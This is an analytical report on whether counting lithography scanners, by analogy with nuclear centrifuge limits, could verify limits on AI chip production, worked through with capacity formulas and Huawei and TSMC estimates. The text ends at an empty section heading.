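# Installed and operating capacity of chipmaking tools, compared with limits on centrifuges and on dual-use equipment

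## Why an agreement on AI would count chipmaking machines

A lithography scanner projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Every advanced computer chip, including the AI accelerators built to train and run AI models, goes through scanners many times during manufacture. Researchers who draft international agreements on AI mostly want to control these chips, because they are much harder to copy than software. One way to do this would be for each state to declare its scanners and let inspectors count them. Nuclear agreements set a precedent by limiting centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

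Suppose that inspectors working under such an agreement visit a factory and find 100 scanners, the number the state declared. The count confirms the declaration for that building. The inspectors can also estimate the maximum number of wafers the factory could process in a year, using the speed of the scanners and the number of times each wafer has to pass through one. They cannot tell from the count whether the factory processed a tenth of that number or nearly all of it, or whether the wafers held phone processors or AI accelerators.

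### Making an AI accelerator

A factory starts with a blank wafer, usually 300 millimetres across, and builds the circuit on it in layers. For each patterned layer, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a scanner prints the pattern repeatedly until copies cover the surface. The pattern comes from a photomask, a plate that the scanner's light passes through or reflects off before reaching the wafer. One pass of a wafer through a scanner is called an exposure. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material underneath and add new films before the next exposure. An advanced chip needs dozens of exposures, and a wafer typically spends months in the factory.

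The finest layers of the most advanced chips require scanners that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Older deep-ultraviolet scanners print the remaining layers and, with extra exposures, can print some of the fine ones too. An agreement that counted only EUV machines would therefore miss part of a state's chipmaking capacity.

Each chip design needs its own set of photomasks, and the same scanner can print a different product with a different set. The factory cuts each finished wafer into dies, each holding one chip's worth of silicon. The dies of AI accelerators are usually large, often close to the biggest area a scanner can print at once, so a wafer yields far fewer of them than of phone processors.

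A packaging plant turns a bare die into an accelerator by mounting it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Other factories make the memory, using their own scanners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging. Inspectors who count scanners in a processor factory therefore cover only one of several stages, and a shortage at any other stage could keep accelerator production well below what those scanners allow.

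### Centrifuges, enrichment and breakout time

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. The enrichment level is the percentage of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, and weapon-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. A centrifuge spins a gas containing uranium so that the heavier molecules collect near the wall and the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only a little, so operators pipe many together into a cascade, which passes the richer gas forward for more enrichment and the poorer gas back.

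Engineers measure the work a cascade has done in separative work units (SWU) rather than kilograms, because a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes far more work to produce than a kilogram enriched to 4%. They calculate SWU from the amounts and enrichment levels of the uranium feed, the product, and the depleted waste. A centrifuge's capacity is measured in SWU per year.

Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its planning figure for one bomb. Producing that much at 90% from natural uranium, with waste at 0.3%, takes about 5,400 SWU. A plant with a capacity of 5,400 SWU per year would need a year, and one twice as large would need six months. A state that already held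 enough uranium at 4% would finish much sooner, because most of the separative work goes into enriching uranium from 0.7% to 4%. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran therefore limited the country's uranium stockpile as well as its centrifuges.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours halting the development of AI systems far more capable than people. It borrows the nuclear term "breakout time" for the period between a group's first attempt to create a superintelligence and its success. This period covers much more than the nuclear one. Iran's breakout time would end when it had the material for a bomb, whereas the AI period includes producing chips, assembling a data centre and training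 a model. Faster chip production would shorten only the first of these steps, and would make no difference to a group that already had enough chips.

### What the proposals ask of chip factories

The idea of declaring chipmaking machines goes back at least to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker imagined an agreement under which states report the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifiers of their cutting-edge AI chips "and of the machines that make them", and asked how inspectors could check the reports. Baker wanted to show that methods from nuclear arms control could be used to check them, and did not recommend the agreement as policy.

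The machines matter in that scheme because a state could make chips in secret in several ways. It could declare all its machines but under-report what they produce. To counter this, Baker suggested putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, and monitoring the materials a factory buys and the shipments that leave it. The state could also hide extra machines inside a declared factory. Inspectors might find these by searching the site and comparing the building with its declared layout. Or it could build an entire secret factory, which would have to be found through satellites, suppliers' sales records and inspections at short notice. An inventory of machines helps most against hidden machines, and gives no protection against a state that declares every scanner but under-reports its output.

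Later proposals keep the inspections but give less detail about the inventory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list physical inspection and continuous monitoring of chip factories among the measures states could put in place within a year. Inspectors would use cameras, interviews with employees and audits of inventory to check that the plants "have the manufacturing capacity claimed" and do no unauthorised production. A count of scanners is a reasonable test of claimed capacity, but it could miss unauthorised production on machines already counted. Scher and Thiergart also propose creating a registry of production facilities and tracking key parts of the supply chain, including EUV machines. They consider the tracking harder, requiring one to three years of preparation, and leave its details to future work.

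Article VI of MIRI's draft treaty has the fullest provisions. An international technical body would coordinate monitoring of every plant that makes or might make AI chips. Monitoring would run from the fabrication of processors and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly, until the finished chips are in declared data centres. Production of AI chips would stop where monitoring proved impossible.

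The article treats the machines more strictly than the chips. Sales of AI chips among members would have a presumption of approval, but sales of the equipment that makes them, expressly including lithography machines, would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The rule covers transfers within a member state as well as between states, so an American factory that wanted another lithography machine for AI chips would need China's agreement, and a Chinese factory would need the United States' agreement. Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that AI chips typically last a few years while a factory can produce them for many, and that a state might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

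Article VI also allows the Council to cap the total annual production of AI chips. The stated purpose is to stop states from accumulating "excess chip production capacity that could enable rapid breakout". But a cap on production does not remove excess capacity, because a state with enough scanners to make a million accelerators a year could comply by making a hundred thousand and still have the machines for a rapid breakout. Only the rules on equipment sales limit additions to that capacity directly, and they do not cover machines already installed.

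Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the MIRI draft and Scher and Thiergart's report. By their classification, three include inspections of chip factories, two include caps on chip production, and none includes both. They classify the monitoring in the MIRI draft as chip tracking, and they have no category for an inventory of scanners. They argue that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. But if a dangerous AI system came to need less computing power, they say, a smaller and simpler factory might be enough, and tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips would then strengthen the controls. They expect hidden data centres to become a problem before hidden factories do, so on their account the equipment inventory is a precaution for later.

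Some proposals would examine chips instead of the machines that make them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests working with the few companies that make cutting-edge chips, since they can see much of their customers' designs, and taking finished chips apart to infer their performance. These methods suit a ban on better chips, but they are less useful for limiting the number of chips, because a sample shows what kind of chip a factory makes but not how many it makes.

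No international agreement appears to limit chip production as of early December 2026. In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, their leaders agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chips remained a point of dispute between them, according to a report from the same meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The United States and a group of partners also signed a declaration that month, but it concerns protecting sensitive AI technology from adversaries (박, 2026, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*). American export controls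 restrict who may buy advanced chips and the tools to make them, but do not limit how many chips a state may produce for itself.

### The appeal of a count, and its weakness

The attraction of counting scanners is easiest to see next to the alternative of counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. An accelerator fits in a suitcase. An EUV scanner is about the size of a bus, needs a purpose-built clean room, and comes from a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, which builds such machines by the dozen each year. Negotiators could plausibly start with the manufacturer's own delivery records and then go and look. (For deep-ultraviolet scanners this is harder, as there are more makers and far more machines in use.)

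Scanners are also slow to build, so a state could not easily double its stock between two inspections. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. Even so, the company expects to fall short of demand in both years, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. Some customers already want to secure orders for 2030, according to Shilov (2026) in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*. Together, the two increases would raise capacity by 69%, so the later a freeze on the number of scanners came, the more capacity it would leave in place.

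Companies would probably also accept a count more readily than most other inspections. Inspectors can count scanners without learning whose chips the factory makes or how those chips work. Inspecting photomasks and production records would reveal both, and Baker found that worries about commercial and state secrets had affected nuclear negotiations throughout.

The drawback of this discretion is that the information companies would most like to protect is also what distinguishes an AI accelerator from a phone processor. Baker reasoned that secret production can be ruled out only if a state reports truthfully on its sites, the machines at those sites and the machines' production levels. Counting the 100 scanners in the factory establishes which machines are present, but only at that site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the processes used to make AI chips also produce smartphone chips,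 so they rely on differences in the finished chips, such as an AI chip's large HBM capacity, to tell the two apart.

Their draft defines AI chipmaking equipment as equipment "used to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips", and it lets members sell each other equipment for other advanced chips without restriction. Two identical scanners could therefore fall under different rules depending on what their owners intended to print. A factory could freely buy a scanner to make phone processors and later load it with the photomasks for an AI accelerator. Monitoring of plants that might make AI chips is supposed to detect the change, but inspectors would have to watch what the scanner prints.

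## Installed capacity, operating capacity and output

Suppose that in the factory with 100 scanners, engineers are still setting up five and another five are waiting for parts. The other 90 can run, but managers have switched off 15 because orders are low, which leaves 75 running. Five of those print test wafers for a new process, and the other 70 print wafers for sale. Some of the dies on these wafers are faulty, and only the good ones can become chips.

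If an inspector counts 100 scanners in a factory and 75 of them are running, installed capacity is what all 100 could produce at full rate, and operating capacity is what the 75 could produce at full rate. Output is what the factory made in a stated period, by type of product.

A scanner can remain installed after it can no longer run. Immersion scanners are deep-ultraviolet machines that hold a layer of water between lens and wafer to print finer patterns. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report on China's use of these scanners by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, they need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site in China. McGuire (2025), in testimony to the US Congress titled *Protecting the Foundation*, judged that China probably could not keep its deep-ultraviolet scanners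 running without ASML's help. If the servicing ended, China would have the same number of scanners but less operating capacity.

### Availability and utilisation

Chipmakers already keep hour-by-hour records of what their machines do. Most use the terms of E10, a standard that the industry association SEMI introduced in 1986. It divides all of a machine's time into six states that cannot overlap. According to Pomorski's *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification*, companies use E10 data to analyse capacity, and buyers and suppliers use its terms to negotiate what a machine must achieve. The descriptions of the states below follow FabTime (2009), a newsletter for factory managers, but the hours are invented.

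| E10 state | What is happening | Hours in an example week |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | The scanner is printing production wafers | 104 |
| Standby | It could print, but lacks wafers, operators or supporting equipment | 26 |
| Engineering | Engineers are using it for experiments | 8 |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned maintenance or setup | 12 |
| Unscheduled downtime | Repairs, or waiting for them | 8 |
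| Nonscheduled | The factory is closed or has no shift | 10 |

Availability is roughly the share of time in which a machine is fit for use, but people in the same factory disagree about what to include. A maintenance team would count the hours when engineers use a working scanner for experiments, while a production manager would not, because those hours produce nothing to sell. FabTime therefore replaced the word with two E10 terms. Equipment uptime is the sum of productive, standby and engineering time, which comes to 138 of the 168 hours in the example, or 82%. Manufacturing time excludes engineering time and comes to 130 hours, or 77%. Manufacturing time is more useful for estimating chip production, so "availability" in the calculations that follow means manufacturing time as a share of total hours.

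Utilisation is the share of time in which the machine does productive work. FabTime divides productive time by manufacturing time, which gives 104 out of 130 hours, or 80%. Dividing by all the hours in the week gives 62%. Both methods are in use, and INFICON's *A New Metric for the Functional Utilization that Drives Cycle Time* lists several definitions that differ only in the hours they divide by. An agreement that required factories to report utilisation would have to specify which hours to divide by, or two factories with identical weeks could report 62% and 80%.

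It would also need rules for classifying tool hours. Standby time is the clearest sign of spare capacity, so a state that wanted to hide spare capacity would have reason to log standby time as downtime or engineering time. The right category can also be unclear when a factory reports honestly. If engineers work on a scanner that production could not have used anyway, INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* recommends recording the time as downtime, although some factories would record it as engineering time.

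### The formula

The number of wafers that a group of scanners could process in a year follows from five quantities:

**Wafers per year = scanners × wafers per hour × hours per year × availability ÷ exposures per wafer**

Here "wafers per hour" means single passes through one scanner, which is why the formula divides by the number of exposures. A second line converts wafers into working dies for AI accelerators:

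**AI dies per year = wafers per year × dies per wafer × yield × share of wafers given to AI**

Yield is the fraction of dies that work. The first line gives how much the scanners could process if wafers were always waiting for them. Multiplying that by utilisation, as FabTime defines it, gives how much they actually processed.

A count of scanners gives only the first term. Inspectors who also record each machine's model can look up its rated speed, and the number of hours in a year is fixed. The remaining terms depend on how the factory uses its machines. To get an upper bound from a count alone, an analyst has to assume the most productive plausible value for each unknown term.

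### Ninety scanners and 1.6 million dies

Fedasiuk and Torres made a rough calculation of this kind for China. ASML shipped 374 deep-ultraviolet scanners worldwide in 2024, of which 129 were immersion machines. Chinese firms accounted for about 70% of immersion sales, so Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that they bought close to 90. Most were models that can expose 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At 275 an hour for the 8,760 hours in a year, one scanner would make 2.4 million exposures. This assumes no downtime, but it also uses the lower of the two speeds.

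A chip made on a 7-nanometre process (the name of a manufacturing generation, not a measured width) goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Immersion scanners cannot print the dozen or so finest layers in one pass, so a factory without EUV machines splits each into two, three or four exposures. Fedasiuk and Torres concluded that the 90 scanners could sustain "several million" wafers a year. Their inputs give 217 million exposures a year, enough for 2.7 million wafers at exactly 80 exposures each.

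They did not convert the wafers into dies, but other published figures make this possible. The Ascend 910C, the most capable AI accelerator that the Chinese company Huawei sold in 2025, contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. About 80 such dies fit on a wafer, allowing for waste at the edges. A reasonable low figure for yield is 20%, which Fedasiuk and Torres quote as the bottom of the range for a more difficult process at SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. An illustration from Epoch AI leads to nearly the same number. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work and defects fall evenly across the wafer, the yield of a 665-square-millimetre die is 0.7 raised to the power 665/137, or 18%.

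With 80 dies per wafer and a yield of 20%, each wafer gives 16 good dies, so 2.7 million wafers give at most 43 million. Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including those for 600,000 units of the 910C, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. The ceiling of 43 million is 27 times the most that Huawei planned to make.

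The multiple depends heavily on the assumptions. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese factories spend one and a half to two times as many hours per wafer on immersion scanners as TSMC spends on its best EUV machines. If that means as many as 160 exposures rather than 80, the ceiling falls by half. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Good dies per year | Multiple of Huawei's plan |
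|---|---|---|
| None | 43 million | 27 |
| Scanners productive for 62% of all hours, as in the example week | 27 million | 17 |
| 160 exposures per wafer instead of 80 | 22 million | 14 |
| 330 wafers per hour instead of 275 | 52 million | 33 |
| 40 exposures per wafer on immersion scanners | 87 million | 54 |
| Every die works | 217 million | 136 |
| 300 scanners instead of 90 | 145 million | 90 |

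Making the first two changes together still leaves a ceiling about eight times the plan. The 90 scanners are only one year's purchases. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's whole fleet of immersion scanners at several hundred, so the last row uses 300 as an illustration. They found this fleet "almost certainly" sufficient for Huawei's target. The arithmetic supports that finding by a wide margin, so the number of scanners is a very poor guide to how many dies Huawei will make.

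### Where the capacity goes

An estimate of SMIC's own capacity helps to explain the gap. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, conservatively put it at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 for 7-nanometre and finer processes. That is 720,000 a year. At 16 good dies per wafer, Huawei's plan needs 100,000. So the 90 scanners could in theory expose nearly four times as many wafers as SMIC's advanced lines can process, and those lines can process about seven times as many as Huawei's plan requires. (The comparison is loose, since SMIC also uses scanners bought in other years.)

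Some of the first gap is downtime, and some exists because not all 90 scanners went to advanced lines. McGuire says deep-ultraviolet machines pattern most layers of every modern chip, so companies that make memory or older kinds of processor need them too. Other machines may also hold up lithography. An advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, and a factory can go no faster than the scarcest of them allows. In China, the scarcest may well be something other than the scanner. McGuire reports that the United States has blocked all shipments of American tools to China's advanced factories, while the Netherlands and Japan still permitted sales of certain deep-ultraviolet scanners to China as of late 2025. American firms are leading suppliers of the machines that etch wafers, deposit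 films and inspect the results. China does without EUV scanners by splitting a layer into several exposures, which usually adds etching and deposition steps and so makes it rely more on the tools it finds hardest to buy.

The gap between SMIC's capacity and Huawei's needs has more to do with customers and memory. SMIC gives only a small share of its advanced wafers to Ascend dies, because small phone processors are better business while yields on large dies are poor. Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, is competing for the same wafers and aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce describes SMIC's limited advanced capacity as a threat to Cambricon's growth, whereas Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Huawei by the end of 2025. These views can both be right, because SMIC's lines have room for all of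 Huawei's dies, but the wafers it promises to Huawei are unavailable to Cambricon.

Memory is the tighter limit. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B, but they forecast only 805,000 finished accelerators because Huawei lacked the HBM to complete the rest. They also noted that in trade talks with Washington that year, Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM, not for more lithography tools or access to TSMC. This suggests that Beijing did not consider itself short of lithography tools.

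More chips are lost in packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages succeed when it estimates Huawei's past use of memory, and a failed package can waste two good dies and the memory beside them. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that it takes around eight months to go from starting a wafer at SMIC to finishing a packaged Ascend, compared with about three for similar processes at TSMC. On that schedule, a wafer that SMIC starts in May 2026 would become an accelerator in January 2027. An inspector who compared a year's exposures with the same year's chips would therefore be looking at two largely different sets of wafers.

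### Estimates of what Huawei makes

Forecasts of Huawei's production in 2026 range from about 250,000 to 2 million accelerators. Patel and colleagues gave the low estimate in September 2025. They expected the stock of foreign HBM to run out and CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 units of the 910C. They calculated that SMIC's dies would have supported more than 5 million units if memory were unlimited, so on their figures the memory shortage alone cuts production by a factor of about 17.

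Epoch AI's more recent median estimate is 1.5 million, which matches what Huawei itself expects to ship according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI built up the number from sources of memory:

- 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT can already make in volume
- 430,000 units of the 910C, using what remains of the foreign HBM stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025
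- 240,000 units of the 950DT with Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 units of the 950DT with smuggled HBM

The third item is close to the whole earlier forecast. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues roughly agree on how many accelerators China's own HBM can support, and the 950PR accounts for most of the difference between their estimates. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then designed the 950PR for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. The estimate could therefore rise from 300,000 accelerators to 1.5 million without a change in the number of scanners. The smuggled quantities are much less certain, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate of them highly speculative.

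*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) assumes the figure of 2 million to show that Huawei would trail the American chip designer Nvidia even in a very favourable case. TrendForce, summarising the report, calls the assumption highly optimistic.

Each accelerator in Epoch AI's estimate has two dies, so 1.5 million of them contain 3 million dies, nearly twice the number in Huawei's reported plan. Huawei reduced the area of each die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950 series, probably to improve yield. About 143 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, and under the same assumption about defects 35% of them work, so a wafer gives about 50 good dies instead of 16 or fewer. The mixture of accelerators in Epoch AI's estimate therefore needs roughly 100,000 wafers, about the same as the original plan, and almost the same amount of work from the scanners.

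Yield is the other disputed input. After a teardown of a Huawei phone processor, TechInsights judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that SMIC's newest process would produce too few good dies for data-centre AI chips to be viable. But Epoch AI believes Huawei is making the 950 series on that process. The series' smaller dies may make this possible.

Some estimates measure computing power instead of counting chips. The Institute for Progress, in figures published by the Hudson Institute, expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators in 2026, about 1 to 2% of American production. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's alone. Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so a forecast of 1.5 million accelerators conflicts less with a forecast of 160,000 B300-equivalents than it appears to.

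### When the ceiling fails

A ceiling is only as good as its most cautious-looking input. The figure of 43 million dies is a useful order of magnitude, but it would be a mistake to write it into an agreement as the most that 90 scanners could make. It assumes a yield of 20%, and yields improve with practice. It assumes 275 wafers an hour, when some of the machines may reach 330, and owners can upgrade scanners after delivery. (Experts have had similar disputes over the output of Iran's centrifuges.)

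A less obvious weakness is that the calculation assumes all 80 lithography steps use immersion scanners. A factory can print the coarser layers on simpler machines, and 245 of the deep-ultraviolet scanners that ASML shipped in 2024 were not immersion models. If simpler scanners took half the steps, the same 90 immersion machines could handle twice as many wafers. An investor planning for bad conditions would therefore assume many immersion exposures per wafer and a low yield, while a treaty negotiator setting an upper bound has to assume few exposures and a yield near 100%. Changing only the yield already raises the bound for the 90 scanners to 217 million dies, or 136 times Huawei's plan.

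The count may also be too low, because ASML's delivery records would not show scanners built in China. Fedasiuk and Torres cite a 2025 news report that SMIC was testing the first Chinese-made immersion scanner, and AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* treats China's ability to build its own machines as one of the central questions in the competition over computing power. At 2.4 million exposures a year each, four scanners could print all 100,000 wafers that Huawei's plan requires. With 160 exposures per wafer and the working hours of the example week, it would take 11. An inventory of several hundred scanners that missed a dozen could therefore overlook enough lithography for a programme the size of Huawei's, although the secret factory would still need the memory and every other kind of tool.

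Even a correct bound on production covers only dies printed on the scanners that inspectors counted. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls and relied on them through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC expanded. In those years, even an accurate bound on SMIC's production would have missed most of the dies going into Huawei's accelerators.

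## One scanner can make phone chips or AI chips

The share of wafers given to AI is the term in the formula for AI dies that a factory can change most easily. Operators leave the scanners in place, load different photomasks and select a different recipe, and the next wafers become a different product.

The recipe is the list of settings for every step. For a scanner, it includes the dose of light, the focus, and the marks used to line up each layer with the one below. For the other machines, it includes settings such as the thickness of a film and how long an etch lasts. Chip designs made with the same process can share most of the recipe and differ mainly in their masks.

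The scanner also does about the same work for either product. It prints an area of up to 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) at a time, then moves to the next spot on the wafer. A mask can fill that area with one 800-square-millimetre accelerator die or eight phone dies of about 100 square millimetres each. The number of spots on the wafer hardly changes, so a record of wafers per hour would look much the same for both. To find out which product was being made, inspectors would need information about the masks, for example from a register of them.

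### How far a factory can change its product

Switching between chip designs on the same process is the easiest change, and leading factories do it every day. Apple buys wafers made on N3E, a version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *Apple-TSMC*). Google's TPU v7, an AI accelerator, also uses N3E (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*). TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* lists AI, smartphones, cars, connected devices and the bottom layer of HBM stacks among the uses of TSMC's 3-nanometre chips. Fab 18, TSMC's main site for advanced chips, had four customers in 2020 and 45 in 2025.

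In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked how demand was divided among central processors, graphics processors and custom AI chips. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, gave no numbers but said that all three use "the same kind of leading-edge technologies" and that TSMC works with customers to balance the wafers among them.

Moving equipment between process generations takes more work, because the recipes change and some steps need different machines, but TSMC is doing this too. Wei said that the company continues to convert 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to 3-nanometre production and shares capacity flexibly among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes. Chiam and colleagues add that TSMC is moving the processing of some layers of its 3-nanometre wafers to other factories. Scanners in two buildings may therefore work on the same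 wafer, so a ceiling calculated from one building's scanners could be too low.

TSMC has not said how many tools it converted, but press reports of its capacity suggest that the number is substantial. Its 3-nanometre capacity was 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, according to 정's *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached 160,000 to 175,000, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026). None of TSMC's three new 3-nanometre factories had opened by then, and the first should start volume production in the first half of 2027. The extra 30,000 to 55,000 wafers a month must therefore have come from existing buildings, which Chiam and colleagues say were short of space for new equipment. Converted tools probably supplied a good part of the increase, along with higher productivity.

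TSMC's accounts are less clear. The 5-nanometre share of its wafer revenue fell from 33% in the second quarter to 28% in the third, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, but total revenue grew by 17.6% in Taiwan dollars. If wafers kept the same share of total revenue, 5-nanometre revenue was almost flat. Either TSMC converted few 5-nanometre tools in those months, or higher prices and productivity made up for the lost capacity.

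The conversion is also limited evidence of a move from phones to AI, because some of the converted tools may already have been making AI accelerators. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 accelerators on its 5-nanometre family of processes, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. The conversion shows that equipment can switch to a different process, but the evidence that it can switch between phone and AI chips comes from the processes they share.

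Moving from logic chips, such as processors, to other kinds of chip is harder still. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, reported from a TSMC event that TSMC has never closed a factory and instead converts old ones to specialty chips that the same generation of equipment can make. Switching to memory is a bigger change, because each cell of ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores its bit as charge in a capacitor, which a standard logic process does not build. A memory maker could reuse a logic factory's scanners but would need to replace many of the machines around them. Changing from ordinary DRAM to HBM is much easier, because HBM is made of stacked DRAM dies.

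### What 10,000 wafers hold

A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

**Dies per wafer = π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)**

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the partial dies around the edge, which are a larger share of the first term when the dies are large.

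The formula gives 640 phone dies of 100 square millimetres each (707 minus 67) on a wafer 300 millimetres across, or about 65 accelerator dies of 800 square millimetres each (88 minus 24). The accelerator die has eight times the area, but the wafer holds only about a tenth as many.

Defects widen the gap. Kundojjala and colleagues put TSMC's 3-nanometre yield above 80% for a die of 150 square millimetres. If defects are spread evenly across the wafer, a yield of exactly 80% at that size implies a yield of 86% for the phone die and 30% for the accelerator die.

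| For 10,000 wafers a month | Phone die, 100 mm² | Accelerator die, 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 640 | 65 |
| Dies per month | 6.4 million | 650,000 |
| Yield in this example | 86% | 30% |
| Good dies per month | 5.5 million | 200,000 |

The 30% is pessimistic, because designers put spare circuits in large chips and can sell a die with a few faulty parts switched off.

Suppose this factory makes only phone chips and then switches 5% of its wafers to accelerators. It loses 320,000 of its 6.4 million phone dies a month, a drop that could easily be mistaken for a slow month in the phone market. It gains about 32,000 accelerator dies a month, or 390,000 a year, of which about 120,000 would work at the yield in the table. The number of scanners and the number of wafers do not change.

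### How TSMC divides its wafers in 2026

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors. It publishes its revenue by type of use, but not how many wafers go to each product. High-performance computing brought in 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%, with 4% each for cars and connected devices. In the first quarter of 2020, smartphones led with 49% and high-performance computing brought in 30%, according to Kundojjala and colleagues.

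These shares are a poor measure of how many wafers go to AI chips. High-performance computing includes Apple's chips for tablets and personal computers, as well as ordinary server processors. AI chips also bring in more money per wafer, partly because customers pay TSMC to package them. Inspectors who took 68% as the AI share of wafers would probably overestimate it.

Chiam and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis model the wafers directly. In March they estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, and that most of the rest would go to smartphones and central processors. They expect AI's share to reach 86% in 2027, partly because phone makers are moving to the 2-nanometre process. Their AI category includes networking chips and the central processors that sit beside accelerators, so the share for accelerators alone is lower. The parties to an agreement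 would need to decide whether to count those supporting chips. Wei said that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, are raising demand for central processors in AI data centres.

Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* projects that Nvidia will account for 22% of TSMC's revenue in 2026 and Apple for 18%. But Kundojjala and colleagues do not expect Nvidia to overtake Apple in 3-nanometre wafer use until the last quarter of 2027. Both can be true because Nvidia was still shipping more Blackwell chips, which use the older process, than newer Rubin chips. Supply-chain sources cited in Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) say that the two companies dominate TSMC's advanced capacity, and that Amazon's chip-design arm, Annapurna, recently gained a larger allocation at 3 nanometres.

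Chiam and colleagues describe TSMC as a kingmaker that gives AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics. But Wei said in April that TSMC does not favour some customers over others when supply is short, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. Either way, how TSMC divides its capacity depends on orders and contracts, which can change much faster than the equipment.

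Chiam and colleagues expect smartphones to use 437,000 wafers at 3 nanometres in 2026. They calculate that if TSMC gave a quarter of those to accelerators, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin processors or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, provided that memory and packaging were available. That quarter is only about 6% of the year's 3-nanometre capacity, which averages around 155,000 wafers a month. The estimate implies between six and seven Rubins per wafer, far below the 65 dies in the example, because each Rubin contains two very large dies and many dies fail.

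Total output can also exceed nominal capacity. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines at more than 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. Declared capacity is therefore a planning number, and it would be unsafe to treat it as an upper bound on output.

### Conversion time

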